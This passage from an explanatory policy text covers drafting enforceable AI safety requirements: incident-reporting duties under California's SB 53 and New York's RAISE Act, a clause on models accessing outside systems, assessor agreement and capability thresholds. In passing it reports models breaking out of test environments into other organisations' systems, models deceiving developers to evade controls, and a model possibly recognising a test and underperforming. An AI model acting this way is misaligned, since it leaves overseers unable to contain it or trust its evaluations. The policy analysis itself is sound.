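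The two traditions differ most over "should". A company that ignores an ISO recommendation doesn't have to explain why. Under RFC 2119 it needs a valid reason, and an auditor can't judge whether a reason is valid without knowing what the recommendation was for. For example, if a standard says a developer SHOULD let an independent party test each model, and the developer skips a test because the model has no buyers, Carla would accept that reason but Ana wouldn't.

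Drafters can avoid this problem with a duty to comply or explain: "The developer shall let an independent party test each model before release, or shall publish its reason for not doing so." If a developer skips the test, the auditor checks only that it has published a reason, and readers can judge that reason themselves. But this is a large concession for anyone who wanted every model tested.

California's main law on frontier models, SB 53, uses all three levels for incident reports. A frontier developer "shall report" critical safety incidents involving its frontier models, may amend a report when it learns more, and is "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents involving less powerful models (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). An auditor can ignore the last provision, but a company that wants to report such incidents can cite it to its lawyers.

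Committees often settle an argument by weakening "shall" to "should". Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), in *KANBrief 2/15*, a German newsletter on workplace safety and standards, warn that judges and contractual partners might expect a company to have known and followed even the non-binding parts of a standard. A developer that accepts "should" as a compromise may therefore take on more of an obligation than it realizes. Miesner and Mattiuzzo advise committees to decide clearly whether a requirement is necessary, and to consider dropping it if it isn't.

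### Performance, design and process

Under ISO and IEC's drafting rules, a requirement should describe performance rather than design whenever possible. In their example of a table, a design requirement would specify four wooden legs, while a performance requirement would specify the forces the table has to withstand. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade contains a similar rule, partly because design requirements can shut out a foreign manufacturer whose tables stand well on three steel legs. Performance wording also suits parties with different reasons, since the same load limit works equally well for a buyer worried about injury and one worried about broken dishes.

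ISO/IEC (2021) follows its rule on performance with one on verifiability. Committees should include only requirements that somebody can verify, which rules out wording such as "sufficiently strong". Drafters can follow both rules at once when they write requirements for a table, but this is much harder for AI.

One difficulty is that nobody has agreed how safe an AI system must be. Levy and Perl (2026) argue in *Bounding the Black Box* that no major AI framework sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk or gives a technical method for checking that a system meets one. They contrast this with aviation, where the probability of a safety-critical function such as flight control failing must not exceed one in a billion per hour.

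Another difficulty is measurement. Suppose a draft allowed a model to break out of its test environment in at most 1 in 10,000 tasks. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no break-out in *n* independent tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit needs enough clean tasks to satisfy this condition:

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≈ 30,000

For aviation's limit, the same calculation gives about three billion hours without a failure. The test tasks must also resemble the model's later work, because small differences can matter a lot. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5–20% of the time after minor changes to a prompt's formatting. A model might also behave better when it recognises a test.

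Levy and Perl propose that a public authority choose the acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions it applies to, and that a statistical test then estimate whether the system stays below that limit. This could suit parties who disagree about reasons, since they could bargain over the limit without changing the test. On small neural networks of about 300 neurons, for which exact answers are available, the estimates were off by less than 1%. But the method models random variation, not deliberate attack, so it would do little for Ben. Levy and Perl also concede that its main statistical assumption doesn't hold everywhere, and give language models as one example.

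Aviation is a more complicated precedent than the comparison suggests. The one-in-a-billion limit applies to a function of the aircraft. Engineers developing the software follow a standard called DO-178, which prescribes a traceable development process because nobody can test a program for three billion hours either.

Most AI standards, including EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001, prescribe processes, and so do the new state laws. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework describing how they approach ten subjects, including cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors. A company can start this work immediately and an auditor can inspect the records, without the parties having to agree on how much danger is acceptable.

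The obvious weakness is that a developer can write down a poor method and follow it perfectly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want to prevent audits from becoming "a checkbox exercise". They argue that auditors should examine a whole company, including models it uses only internally, and should choose their own measures instead of just confirming the company's. That would make a useless test harder to hide. Two auditors could also more easily reach different verdicts on the same developer, so Brundage and colleagues also want a standard audit process and, where feasible, procedures that others can reproduce.

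### Borrowing a definition from the OECD

A requirement can have all six parts and still fail because the parties mean different things by one of its nouns. Drafters can avoid much of this disagreement by borrowing a definition. The most successful one in AI policy is the definition of "AI system" from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD published it in 2019 and revised it in November 2023. The table compares the two versions with the laws that drew on them.

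| | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act | SB 53 and RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term defined | AI system | AI system | AI system | AI model |
| Objectives | Human-defined | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
| Operation | Makes its outputs | Infers from its input how to generate outputs | As OECD, 2023 | As OECD, 2023 |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations or decisions | Adds "content" | As OECD, 2023 | No examples |
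| Change after deployment | Not mentioned | Systems vary in adaptiveness | System "may" adapt | Not mentioned |

The OECD added "content" because systems such as ChatGPT produce text and pictures. It dropped "human-defined" because a system can acquire objectives that no person wrote down. In March 2024, the OECD published a memorandum explaining each part of the definition. For example, an objective is explicit when a programmer writes it as a rule, and may be implicit when the system learns it from training data. The memorandum is for readers who want the reasoning, much like an informative annex, and a legislature can copy the definition without adopting the memorandum.

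This definition has spread partly because it contains no reason to regulate AI, so it can be used both by someone who wants to promote AI exports and by someone who fears AI could cause human extinction. It is also very broad, and the memorandum accepts that particular uses may need extra criteria. SB 53 and RAISE add criteria in stages: an AI model must be general-purpose to be a "foundation model", and a foundation model becomes a "frontier model" when its training uses more than a certain amount of computing power.

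Jurisdictions that use the same words may still interpret them differently. Guidelines the European Commission published in February 2025 exclude some simple systems, such as those for basic data processing, from the AI Act's definition of an AI system. Another country could adopt identical wording and include them. California and New York also applied the definition to models instead of systems, although the OECD's memorandum treats a model as one component of a system.

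A copied definition can also become outdated. An American federal law of 2020 still has "human-defined objectives", because changing the OECD's text did not change the statute. To keep its own terms current, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year from 2027 whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers. The department must consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a definition applies, which is a good test for any definition.

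### One duty in two states

New York copied much more than a definition from California. Its governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced much of the original text with California's wording but kept several New York provisions, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. The duty to report incidents now looks like this in the two laws:

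| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report what | A frontier developer must report any critical safety incident involving its frontier models | Same |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| When the clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When it determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts that establish a reasonable belief that one has |
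| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours | Same |

The starting point matters as much as the deadline. Suppose an engineer sees suspicious logs on 1 March and the company's investigators confirm an incident on 8 March. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident on 8 March, which would give it until 23 March to report it. A strict official might say the developer discovered it on 1 March and had until 16 March. In New York, the deadline is 4 March if the logs were enough for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, and 11 March if they weren't.

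New York's wording is better because a company can't put off its duty by delaying its conclusion. It still has a small flaw, which is that it joins the two starting points with "or", so a developer might claim that it can choose the later one. Adding "whichever comes first" would have ruled that out.

California's legislature lists hacking, biological attacks and loss of control among the catastrophic risks that concern it. The matching passage in New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) mentions catastrophic risks but gives no examples. Both laws still define "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" in nearly the same words, so New York could leave out some of California's reasons without changing what developers must report.

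Companies like reuse because one compliance team can serve two states. Both laws also let officials designate a federal reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict as the state's own. A developer that chooses to follow the designated rule satisfies the state duty. If it then breaks the federal rule, it also violates the state law.

New York dropped some checkable wording from its requirements. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes a June 2025 version that required test records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests. An early print of the bill from the New York State Senate called for safety protocols that would let a third party "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. Neither provision appears in the current sections on transparency and reporting. New York State Senate's *Section 1421 Transparency requirements*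 (2026) instead requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" ten subjects. California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" the same ten. "Handles" is slightly firmer, since it suggests actual practice, but "in detail" is no easier to check than a phrase like "sufficiently strong".

New York also inherited California's narrow definition of an incident, which shows that a duty can be easy to check and still miss the events people worry about. A theft of model weights (the numbers that training produces) or a loss of control counts only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if there are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way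 that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Many of the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 could qualify only under that last category.

California is now trying to correct this. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to consider extending the duty to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). The agencies' recommendations include wider incident reporting (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)) and a cut in the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours (Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*). They need legislation to take effect (UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). If California enacts them, New York's copy will be out of date within a year or two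 of taking effect, and the two states will have to decide whether matching texts are worth another round of amendments.

### Redrafting a phrase from the White House accord

According to Mascellino, the accord commits companies to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ...". That wording followed disclosures by three signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed their own testing incidents. The phrase was enough for a declaration, but an auditor couldn't apply it. The redraft below is an illustration that no signatory has proposed.

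The easiest change is to name the actor and use a firm verb.

> The developer shall ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.

This wording still serves all three reasons for caring about AI safety that Ana, Ben and Carla represent, and the developer can no longer treat the sentence as an aspiration. But "unintended" doesn't specify whose intention counts. Ana would ask what the developer intended, Carla what the customer intended, and Ben whether the owner of the system wanted the visit. If the requirement refers to permission instead of intention, the auditor has a fact to look for.

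> The developer shall ensure that its models do not access any computer system without its owner's permission.

Ben gains most from this version. It leaves out a case Ana wants covered, in which a model is allowed onto a server and uses it to hide what it is doing, and one Carla wants covered, in which an AI agent with permission to use a customer's files deletes them by mistake. Security agencies would also object, because a government might want a model to enter an enemy's network without permission. Drafters could add an exemption like the one in SB 53, which excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, but foreign signatories might want the same exemption for themselves.

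The sentence also needs a condition, because developers control some uses of a model much better than others.

> When the developer trains, tests or itself uses a model, it shall ensure that the model does not access any computer system without the system owner's permission.

Ana and Ben keep the situations where the recent incidents happened. Carla gives up the most here, since her buyers use models outside the developer's organization. She would probably demand a separate clause on products before agreeing, and the developer would have to decide how much to promise about customers it can't monitor.

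The word "ensure" also makes a requirement hard to check. An auditor can fail a company that has had a break-in, but finding no break-in isn't enough to pass one, so she needs to see what security measures the company has in place.

> When the developer trains, tests or itself uses a model, it shall block the model's access to every outside computer system except those on a list that it approved, with the owners' permission, before the work began. The developer shall log every attempt by the model to reach an outside system that is not on the list.

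The auditor can now connect an unlisted dummy server, instruct a model to contact it, and check that the attempt fails and appears in the log. The log also gives Ana new information, because repeated blocked attempts may show that a model keeps trying to get out. The developer loses flexibility, since its staff must approve each new system in advance. The rule would be impractical for a model that does research on the open web.

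With the new wording, all parties also lose a guarantee about results. If a model used a listed system to break into another system that the developer couldn't see, the developer might still have complied with the new wording. The parties may therefore want to use the new wording for routine audits and keep the previous draft as a duty that the developer breaches whenever a break-in occurs. Developers would resist this combination because they could pass every audit and still be liable.

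The last addition supplies the evidence and a deadline, using New York's trigger for the clock.

> The developer shall keep each list and log for 12 months and show them to the external auditor on request. It shall report any access to an unlisted outside system to the auditor within 72 hours of learning facts that make it reasonable to believe the access occurred.

Carla benefits because a seller can show an auditor's report to buyers. The developer gives up secrecy, and a plaintiff might later obtain the logs in court. A security agency may worry that the logs describe attacks that work, so it would want rules on who can read them.

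The final wording doesn't depend on why a party wants the requirement, but the auditor still relies on the developer's logs. Brundage and colleagues distinguish four levels of assurance and don't consider the top two feasible yet. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. Until the top two levels are feasible, the dummy server is worth the trouble because the auditor sees the result herself.

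### Giving two assessors the same cases

A committee can find out whether its wording works before adopting it. It gives two assessors the same 100 cases, some real and some invented, and each decides alone whether the developer complied. Suppose these are the results:

| | Second assessor: compliant | Second assessor: non-compliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor: compliant | 40 | 15 | 55 |
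| First assessor: non-compliant | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The assessors agree on 70 cases, so their agreement is 0.70. Some of that is luck. Each of them found 55% of the cases compliant, and two people who handed out verdicts at random in those proportions would often match:

Chance agreement = (0.55 × 0.55) + (0.45 × 0.45) = 0.505

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much assessors agree beyond what chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

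κ = (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.39

On a widely used scale, 0.39 counts as "fair", though the scale's labels are arbitrary. The estimate is also rough because it rests on only 100 cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.21 to 0.58. For a rule that carries fines, this is poor, because in 30 of the 100 cases the verdict depended on which assessor the developer got.

The committee should then read those 30 cases. Perhaps 20 of them depend on whether a subsidiary counts as independent. If the committee defines "independent" and the assessors then agree on those 20, finding ten compliant and ten not, agreement rises to 0.90 and kappa to about 0.80. The committee should confirm the result with new assessors and new cases, since the first pair may have learned what the drafters wanted.

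A committee could test whether a requirement can be checked without its reason by giving two assessors different reasons for it. It would tell one that the requirement exists to prevent loss of control and the other that it exists to stop hackers, then compare how often they agree with how often a pair given no reason agrees. If the first pair agrees much less often, the wording still depends on the reason.

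Kappa can mislead when nearly all the cases are alike. If two assessors both find 90 cases compliant but disagree on the other ten, with each finding five of them compliant, they agree 90% of the time, yet kappa is slightly below zero. The committee therefore needs a good mix of cases, including awkward ones such as the unreleased model. A rule can also produce perfect agreement without being useful, as it would if assessors only had to check whether a developer has a document called "Safety Policy".

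Research on AI developers suggests that assessors can largely agree when the questions are narrow. For the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, in 2023, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues scored ten developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, most of them about what a company discloses. Two researchers scored each developer independently and agreed on about 85% of the scores before discussing the rest. However, they used public information and were not deciding whether anyone had broken a rule.

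Experience with a legal duty is less encouraging. Since 2023, New York City has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. The city's enforcement agency reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that his auditors had found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance among the same companies. The auditors may have looked harder, so the gap can't be attributed to the wording alone.

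The wording makes compliance hard to check, though, because the duty covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool qualifies. For a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found published audits from only 18 and could not tell how many of the others had broken the law and how many were exempt. Requiring exempt employers to publish a one-line statement claiming the exemption would have let the researchers count each group.

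## Setting one threshold for parties who fear different things

Many safety requirements apply only from a certain measured level, called a threshold. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla agree that a developer shall restrict access to any model that completes a certain share of the tasks in a hacking test. They still have to choose the share.

Each of them would accept a range of values. Below the range, the rule would catch models that the person considers harmless, and above it the restriction would come too late. Ben, who fears hackers, accepts anything from 10% to 30%. Ana accepts 20–50% and Carla 25–40%. A common threshold exists only if the highest lower bound does not exceed the lowest upper bound:

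max(10, 20, 25) = 25 ≤ min(30, 50, 40) = 30

They can therefore choose any value from 25% to 30%, and nobody has to explain where their range came from.

Now suppose criminals cripple a hospital with the help of a model that scored 22%. Ben will no longer accept a threshold above 20%, so his range shrinks to 10–20%. The highest lower bound is still 25%, but the lowest upper bound is now 20%, so no threshold falls within everyone's range.

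Ben and Ana could still settle on exactly 20%, and Ana and Carla on anything from 25% to 40%, so the deadlock is between Ben and Carla. On a single scale, a deadlock always includes at least one pair whose ranges don't overlap, because if every two ranges overlap, some value lies in all of them. A mediator can look for that pair and work with only those two parties.

More evidence about hackers may not change Carla's lower bound, but that bound also depends on how much the restriction burdens her buyers. If the rule required identity checks instead of closing the model to most customers, she might accept a threshold as low as 15%. Ben would then have to decide whether identity checks are enough.

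### The thresholds in company frameworks

Frontier developers mostly describe their thresholds in words, which makes the ranges harder to compare. Their safety frameworks have served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but partly uses older wording. The table therefore uses version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (effective July 2026), version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025.

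| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets. Critical: develops exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
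| Biological and chemical weapons, lower level | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential | High: gives novices meaningful help to create known threats | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Biological and chemical weapons, upper level | Replaces the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a novel weapon | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or does all the engineering without people | None |
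| Automated AI research | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Speeds up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates |

The companies come closest to agreeing on the lower level for biological weapons. They differ most on OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks, which has no equivalent in the other two frameworks. This gap soon became important. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out capabilities at this level in its model Astra. In September, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks.

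OpenAI's cyber thresholds depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm it would add. A model that can automate attacks but is available only to a few trusted defenders could cross the first kind of threshold without crossing the second.

Crossing a threshold also has different consequences. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* explains that at OpenAI, High capability in cyberattacks or biology triggers both security controls and safeguards against misuse, but in AI self-improvement it triggers only security controls. Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. Two companies could therefore adopt the same threshold but accept different requirements.

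### Deriving a common floor

Anterola and colleagues use "harmonisation" to mean a minimum threshold and a shared way of measuring it, with any company still free to set a stricter threshold for itself. They analyse cyberattacks and biological weapons in terms of expected harm, and automated research in terms of how fast AI is progressing.

For cyberattacks, they propose a series of floors that rise with a model's abilities. The lowest uses a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A developer would have to add safeguards once its model could complete the whole attack at least occasionally, with a budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) and a number of attempts chosen in advance. No model from before 2026 had managed this. Of two models from April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI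 classed GPT-5.5 as High and introduced safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so it triggered no new requirements. The proposed floor would have applied to both companies.

A threshold of zero is easier to defend than 5%, since nobody has to explain why the number isn't 4% or 6%. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, so that one lucky success doesn't decide the result. But with the formula they chose, any success puts the lower end above zero, so a single lucky one is still enough. A model that can do the task may also score zero by chance. If it succeeds 5% of the time, it has about a 60% chance of failing ten attempts in a row (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60) and about a 0.6% chance of failing 100.

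They also convert hacking ability into money, so that thresholds based on ability and thresholds based on harm can share a scale. For each kind of attack, they use this formula:

Expected annual harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

For ransomware against large companies, for example, they assume that AI adds 5,000 attempts a year and that 60% succeed, costing $4 million each, for a total of $12 billion. Across ten kinds of attack, they estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in damage. They compare this with $1 billion, the damage figure in California's definition of catastrophic risk. To stay below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut harmful use to about 1.5% of the level under public access.

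Anterola and colleagues are right to present these figures as illustrations. Their starting point, global cybercrime damage of $500 billion a year, has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. California's $1 billion applies to a single incident, whereas theirs is an annual total. Nearly three-quarters of that total comes from common crimes such as phishing and email fraud. The figures also leave out the help AI gives defenders.

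A bigger difficulty is that, by the same calculation, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add about $49.9 billion a year, roughly fifty times the benchmark. The calculation therefore can't explain why the floor should be at the first completed attack. Anterola and colleagues accept that the floor needs a separate justification, and they base it on the change in ability that a completed attack represents.

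For biological weapons, they propose no working floor, even though the companies' lower thresholds are worded similarly. An attacker has to succeed at several stages, and the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Models already help a lot with finding information but much less with hands-on work, so they may raise the overall chance very little. A useful floor would need estimates of how much a model helps at the hardest stages, and nobody has produced them in a form that all three companies accept. There is also almost no record of sophisticated attacks to check such estimates against.

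Some of the closest evidence comes from Anthropic's trials with human participants. Claude Opus 4 multiplied their scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the factor of 2 that Anthropic chose in advance as a warning sign. The later Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues warn that the trials were small, so these differences may be noise, or that Opus 4.6 may have recognised the test and underperformed.

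Their third floor, for automated research, is the easiest to apply. A company would cross it if AI made progress at least five times faster than the past trend for at least three months. They derive this from Anthropic's doubled pace, which they take to last a year, and OpenAI's fivefold pace over "several months". If *r* is a normal year's progress and *m* is the number of months, the extra progress is:

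Anthropic: (2 − 1) × *r* = *r*

OpenAI: (5 − 1) × *r* × *m*/12 = *r* when *m* = 3

The two thresholds therefore represent the same extra progress if "several" means three. Google DeepMind's "substantially" is vague enough to fit.

To measure progress, Anterola and colleagues suggest the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Mythos Preview scored about 161, compared with 145 for Opus 4.5, which came out 134 days earlier. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, about 2.7 times Anthropic's earlier trend of 16.4 and well below the floor.

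The floor in this example is lenient. Progress had already exceeded Anthropic's factor of two, although only for about four months, and Anthropic also asks whether automation caused the acceleration. Any floor that all the companies accept will tend to match the most lenient company's threshold, since the stricter ones will have acted before a model reaches it. The method finds where developers' ranges overlap and leaves out everyone else's. If Ana's upper bound is twice the usual pace, a fivefold floor is too high for her.

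A later change to Anthropic's research threshold partly helps. Anthropic now compares the pace of progress with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without much help from AI, so steady progress doesn't count, even if it would have slowed without AI. The proposed floor is also based on observed progress. But a model crosses Anthropic's threshold as soon as it could replace the whole research staff, possibly before anyone sees a faster pace. The floor measures only past progress, and a company could delay a release to stay below it.

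Still, a flawed measurement may be better than none. In February, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had needed assessments "more subjective than we would like" to rule out a model having reached an earlier version of its research threshold. But nobody can yet enforce a shared threshold. California, for example, penalises developers for failing to follow their own frameworks, not for missing a threshold common to all of them.

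### Three reasons to accept a risk on the railways

The European railway standard EN 50126 covers reliability and safety, and it doesn't choose between rival reasons for accepting a risk. An informative annex describes three principles, each from a different national tradition:

- Britain's ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", requires an operator to keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. British regulators usually apply this to risks to the public between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 deaths per person per year. They consider higher risks intolerable and lower ones broadly acceptable.
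- France's GAMAB, short for the French for "globally at least as good", requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one.
- Germany's MEM, or minimum endogenous mortality, starts with the lowest death rate from technology and everyday activities in any age group, about 2 in 10,000 a year among children aged 5 to 15. On the assumption that a person is exposed to about 20 technical systems, each may add a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000.

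In this invented example, the doors on a new metro line could trap passengers. The line has 200,000 regular passengers, and its engineers expect 0.4 deaths a year, or 2 per million passengers. A comparable older line has 1.5 per million. Better sensors would cost £4 million and prevent six deaths over 20 years, and the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million.

| Principle | Comparison | Verdict without the sensors |
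|---|---|---|
| ALARP | £4 million / 6 ≈ £0.67 million per death prevented, well below £2 million | Reject |
| GAMAB | 2 per million, above the older line's 1.5 | Reject, unless the new line makes up for it elsewhere |
| MEM | 2 per million, below the limit of 10 | Accept |

If the sensors cost £60 million instead, preventing one death would cost £10 million. A British regulator would probably call that grossly disproportionate and accept the doors as they are, but the doors would still fail GAMAB. The two principles gave the same result in the table but give different results here, although the danger to passengers has not changed.

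EN 50126 deals with this by standardising the process but not the principle used to set the safety target. Engineers identify hazards, estimate how often they will occur and how serious they will be, set a target and show that the design meets it. The body responsible for the railway chooses the principle behind the target. A supplier can follow one process in Britain, France and Germany, but the three countries may still disagree about whether the same doors are acceptable.

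That is inconvenient for trains that cross borders, so in 2015 the EU adopted common targets for technical failures. A design is acceptable if a failure that could directly cause an accident with many deaths happens no more than once in a billion operating hours. National authorities were able to agree on a number without first agreeing on a principle, but they had decades of accident records and fairly similar equipment to work with.

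AI developers already use something like GAMAB. Anthropic allows itself to argue that its models add relatively little to the risks that other developers' models pose anyway, but its board and an independent trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on this argument. The comparison is weaker than on a railway because passengers and regulators have accepted the older metro line, while nobody has formally accepted the risk from existing frontier models.

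The German limit would work badly for AI. A limit of one death per 100,000 people a year would allow 80,000 deaths a year across eight billion people, though it sounds strict for a metro. A system with a yearly 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone would also meet the basic limit, although the principle becomes stricter for accidents with very many deaths. ALARP avoids a fixed limit for most risks, but the developer would have to estimate how many deaths a safeguard prevents, which is what Ana and Carla dispute.

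### When a public authority sets the failure rate

Levy and Perl see a public authority's choice of an acceptable failure rate as a value judgement, much like setting a speed limit, where society accepts some accidents in return for mobility. Engineers then only have to test whether a system meets that rate.

They also suggest dividing the rate into a budget. Their example is a car's automatic braking system, which may fail because of glare, a scratched lens or background noise in the sensor. Suppose glare is present 10% of the time, scratches 1% of the time and noise always. An authority could allow these hourly failure rates under each condition:

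(0.10 × 4×10⁻⁹) + (0.01 × 2×10⁻⁸) + (1 × 4×10⁻¹⁰) = 10⁻⁹

The total allowed failure rate is one in a billion, the figure used in aviation. Parties with different fears could bargain over how to divide a budget like this, each pressing for a low rate on the failure it fears most.

The authority would have to choose a rate that somebody can test. Levy and Perl recommend a formula called Hoeffding's inequality for working out the number of samples in advance. For a limit of one in a billion and 99% confidence, the formula gives:

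*n* = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

By one formula, verifying that an AI system meets a threshold borrowed from aviation would take more than two billion billion samples, even if the test found no failures. Other formulas require far fewer, but the threshold may still be impossible to verify.

A more basic objection is that people who disagree about the harm can't agree on an acceptable failure rate. Suppose Ana and Carla both accept an average of $10 of damage for each hour a model runs. Carla thinks a typical failure costs a customer $10,000, so she accepts one failure every thousand hours. Ana thinks a failure could mean losing control of the model, and she puts the average cost at $10 billion, so she accepts one every billion hours. They have the same attitude to risk, but their acceptable rates differ by a factor of a million.

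Levy and Perl reply that the procedure makes the disagreement visible and forces somebody to settle it before deployment. They want the process to be public and defensible to the people affected, but they leave open how it should work. This is a reasonable answer for a country with a regulator, which can choose a rate and impose it on both sides. In a voluntary coalition, Ana and Carla would have to agree on a rate, and their preferred rates are far apart.

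Setting a separate rate for each type of failure would narrow the gap. Carla might accept a very low rate for loss of control if meeting it cost her buyers little, and ask for a looser limit on ordinary mistakes. Ben would gain much less, because the test doesn't cover deliberate attacks.

### Training compute and revenue

Legislators often avoid the argument about danger by basing thresholds on computing power and revenue. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. California and New York set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations, and they impose their heaviest duties only on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

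A developer can estimate training compute before it starts, using a common rule of thumb:

Operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which puts the model above the European threshold but below the American one. Ana, Ben and Carla could all check that calculation. The result also stays reliable if a model deliberately underperforms on tests, because a poor score doesn't change how much computing went into its training.

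However, the link between training compute and danger weakens over time. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for three years, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations by using about 4 × 10²⁴, and stay below both thresholds. Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses when it runs. In the simulated network attack that Anterola and colleagues use, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no further training. A specialised biology model may also be dangerous with far less training compute than either law's threshold.

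Revenue is even easier to check, because companies already report it to tax authorities and often to investors, but it has even less to do with what a model can do. A well-funded laboratory with no sales could train the most dangerous model in the world, while a company with a large advertising business might exceed the limit with a much safer one. Revenue does give some indication of who can afford an expensive requirement. For that reason alone, legislators who want to protect small firms, and the firms themselves, may accept a revenue threshold.

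Compute therefore works better for deciding who must test a model than for deciding whether the model is safe. If crossing the threshold only means running some tests, the parties will accept a wider range of values, because a badly chosen threshold would do little harm. The test results can then determine which models need expensive safeguards. The AI Act also lets the provider of a model above 10²⁵ operations argue that it poses no systemic risk, and lets the Commission designate a smaller model that does. To designate a smaller model, the Commission has to know enough about it, and the developer has little reason to volunteer the information.

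## Vague wording, and who settles its meaning later

Negotiators who can't agree on a threshold or a definition can still finish their text by choosing a vague standard, writing a phrase with two meanings, or leaving the matter out.

Some systems clearly meet a vague standard and others clearly fail it, but there is no sharp line between them. Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and providers of the most capable models must evaluate them in ways that reflect "the state of the art". A medical system that anyone can open without a password would clearly fail the cybersecurity requirement, but two competent engineers could disagree about whether its maker should hire hackers to attack it every year.

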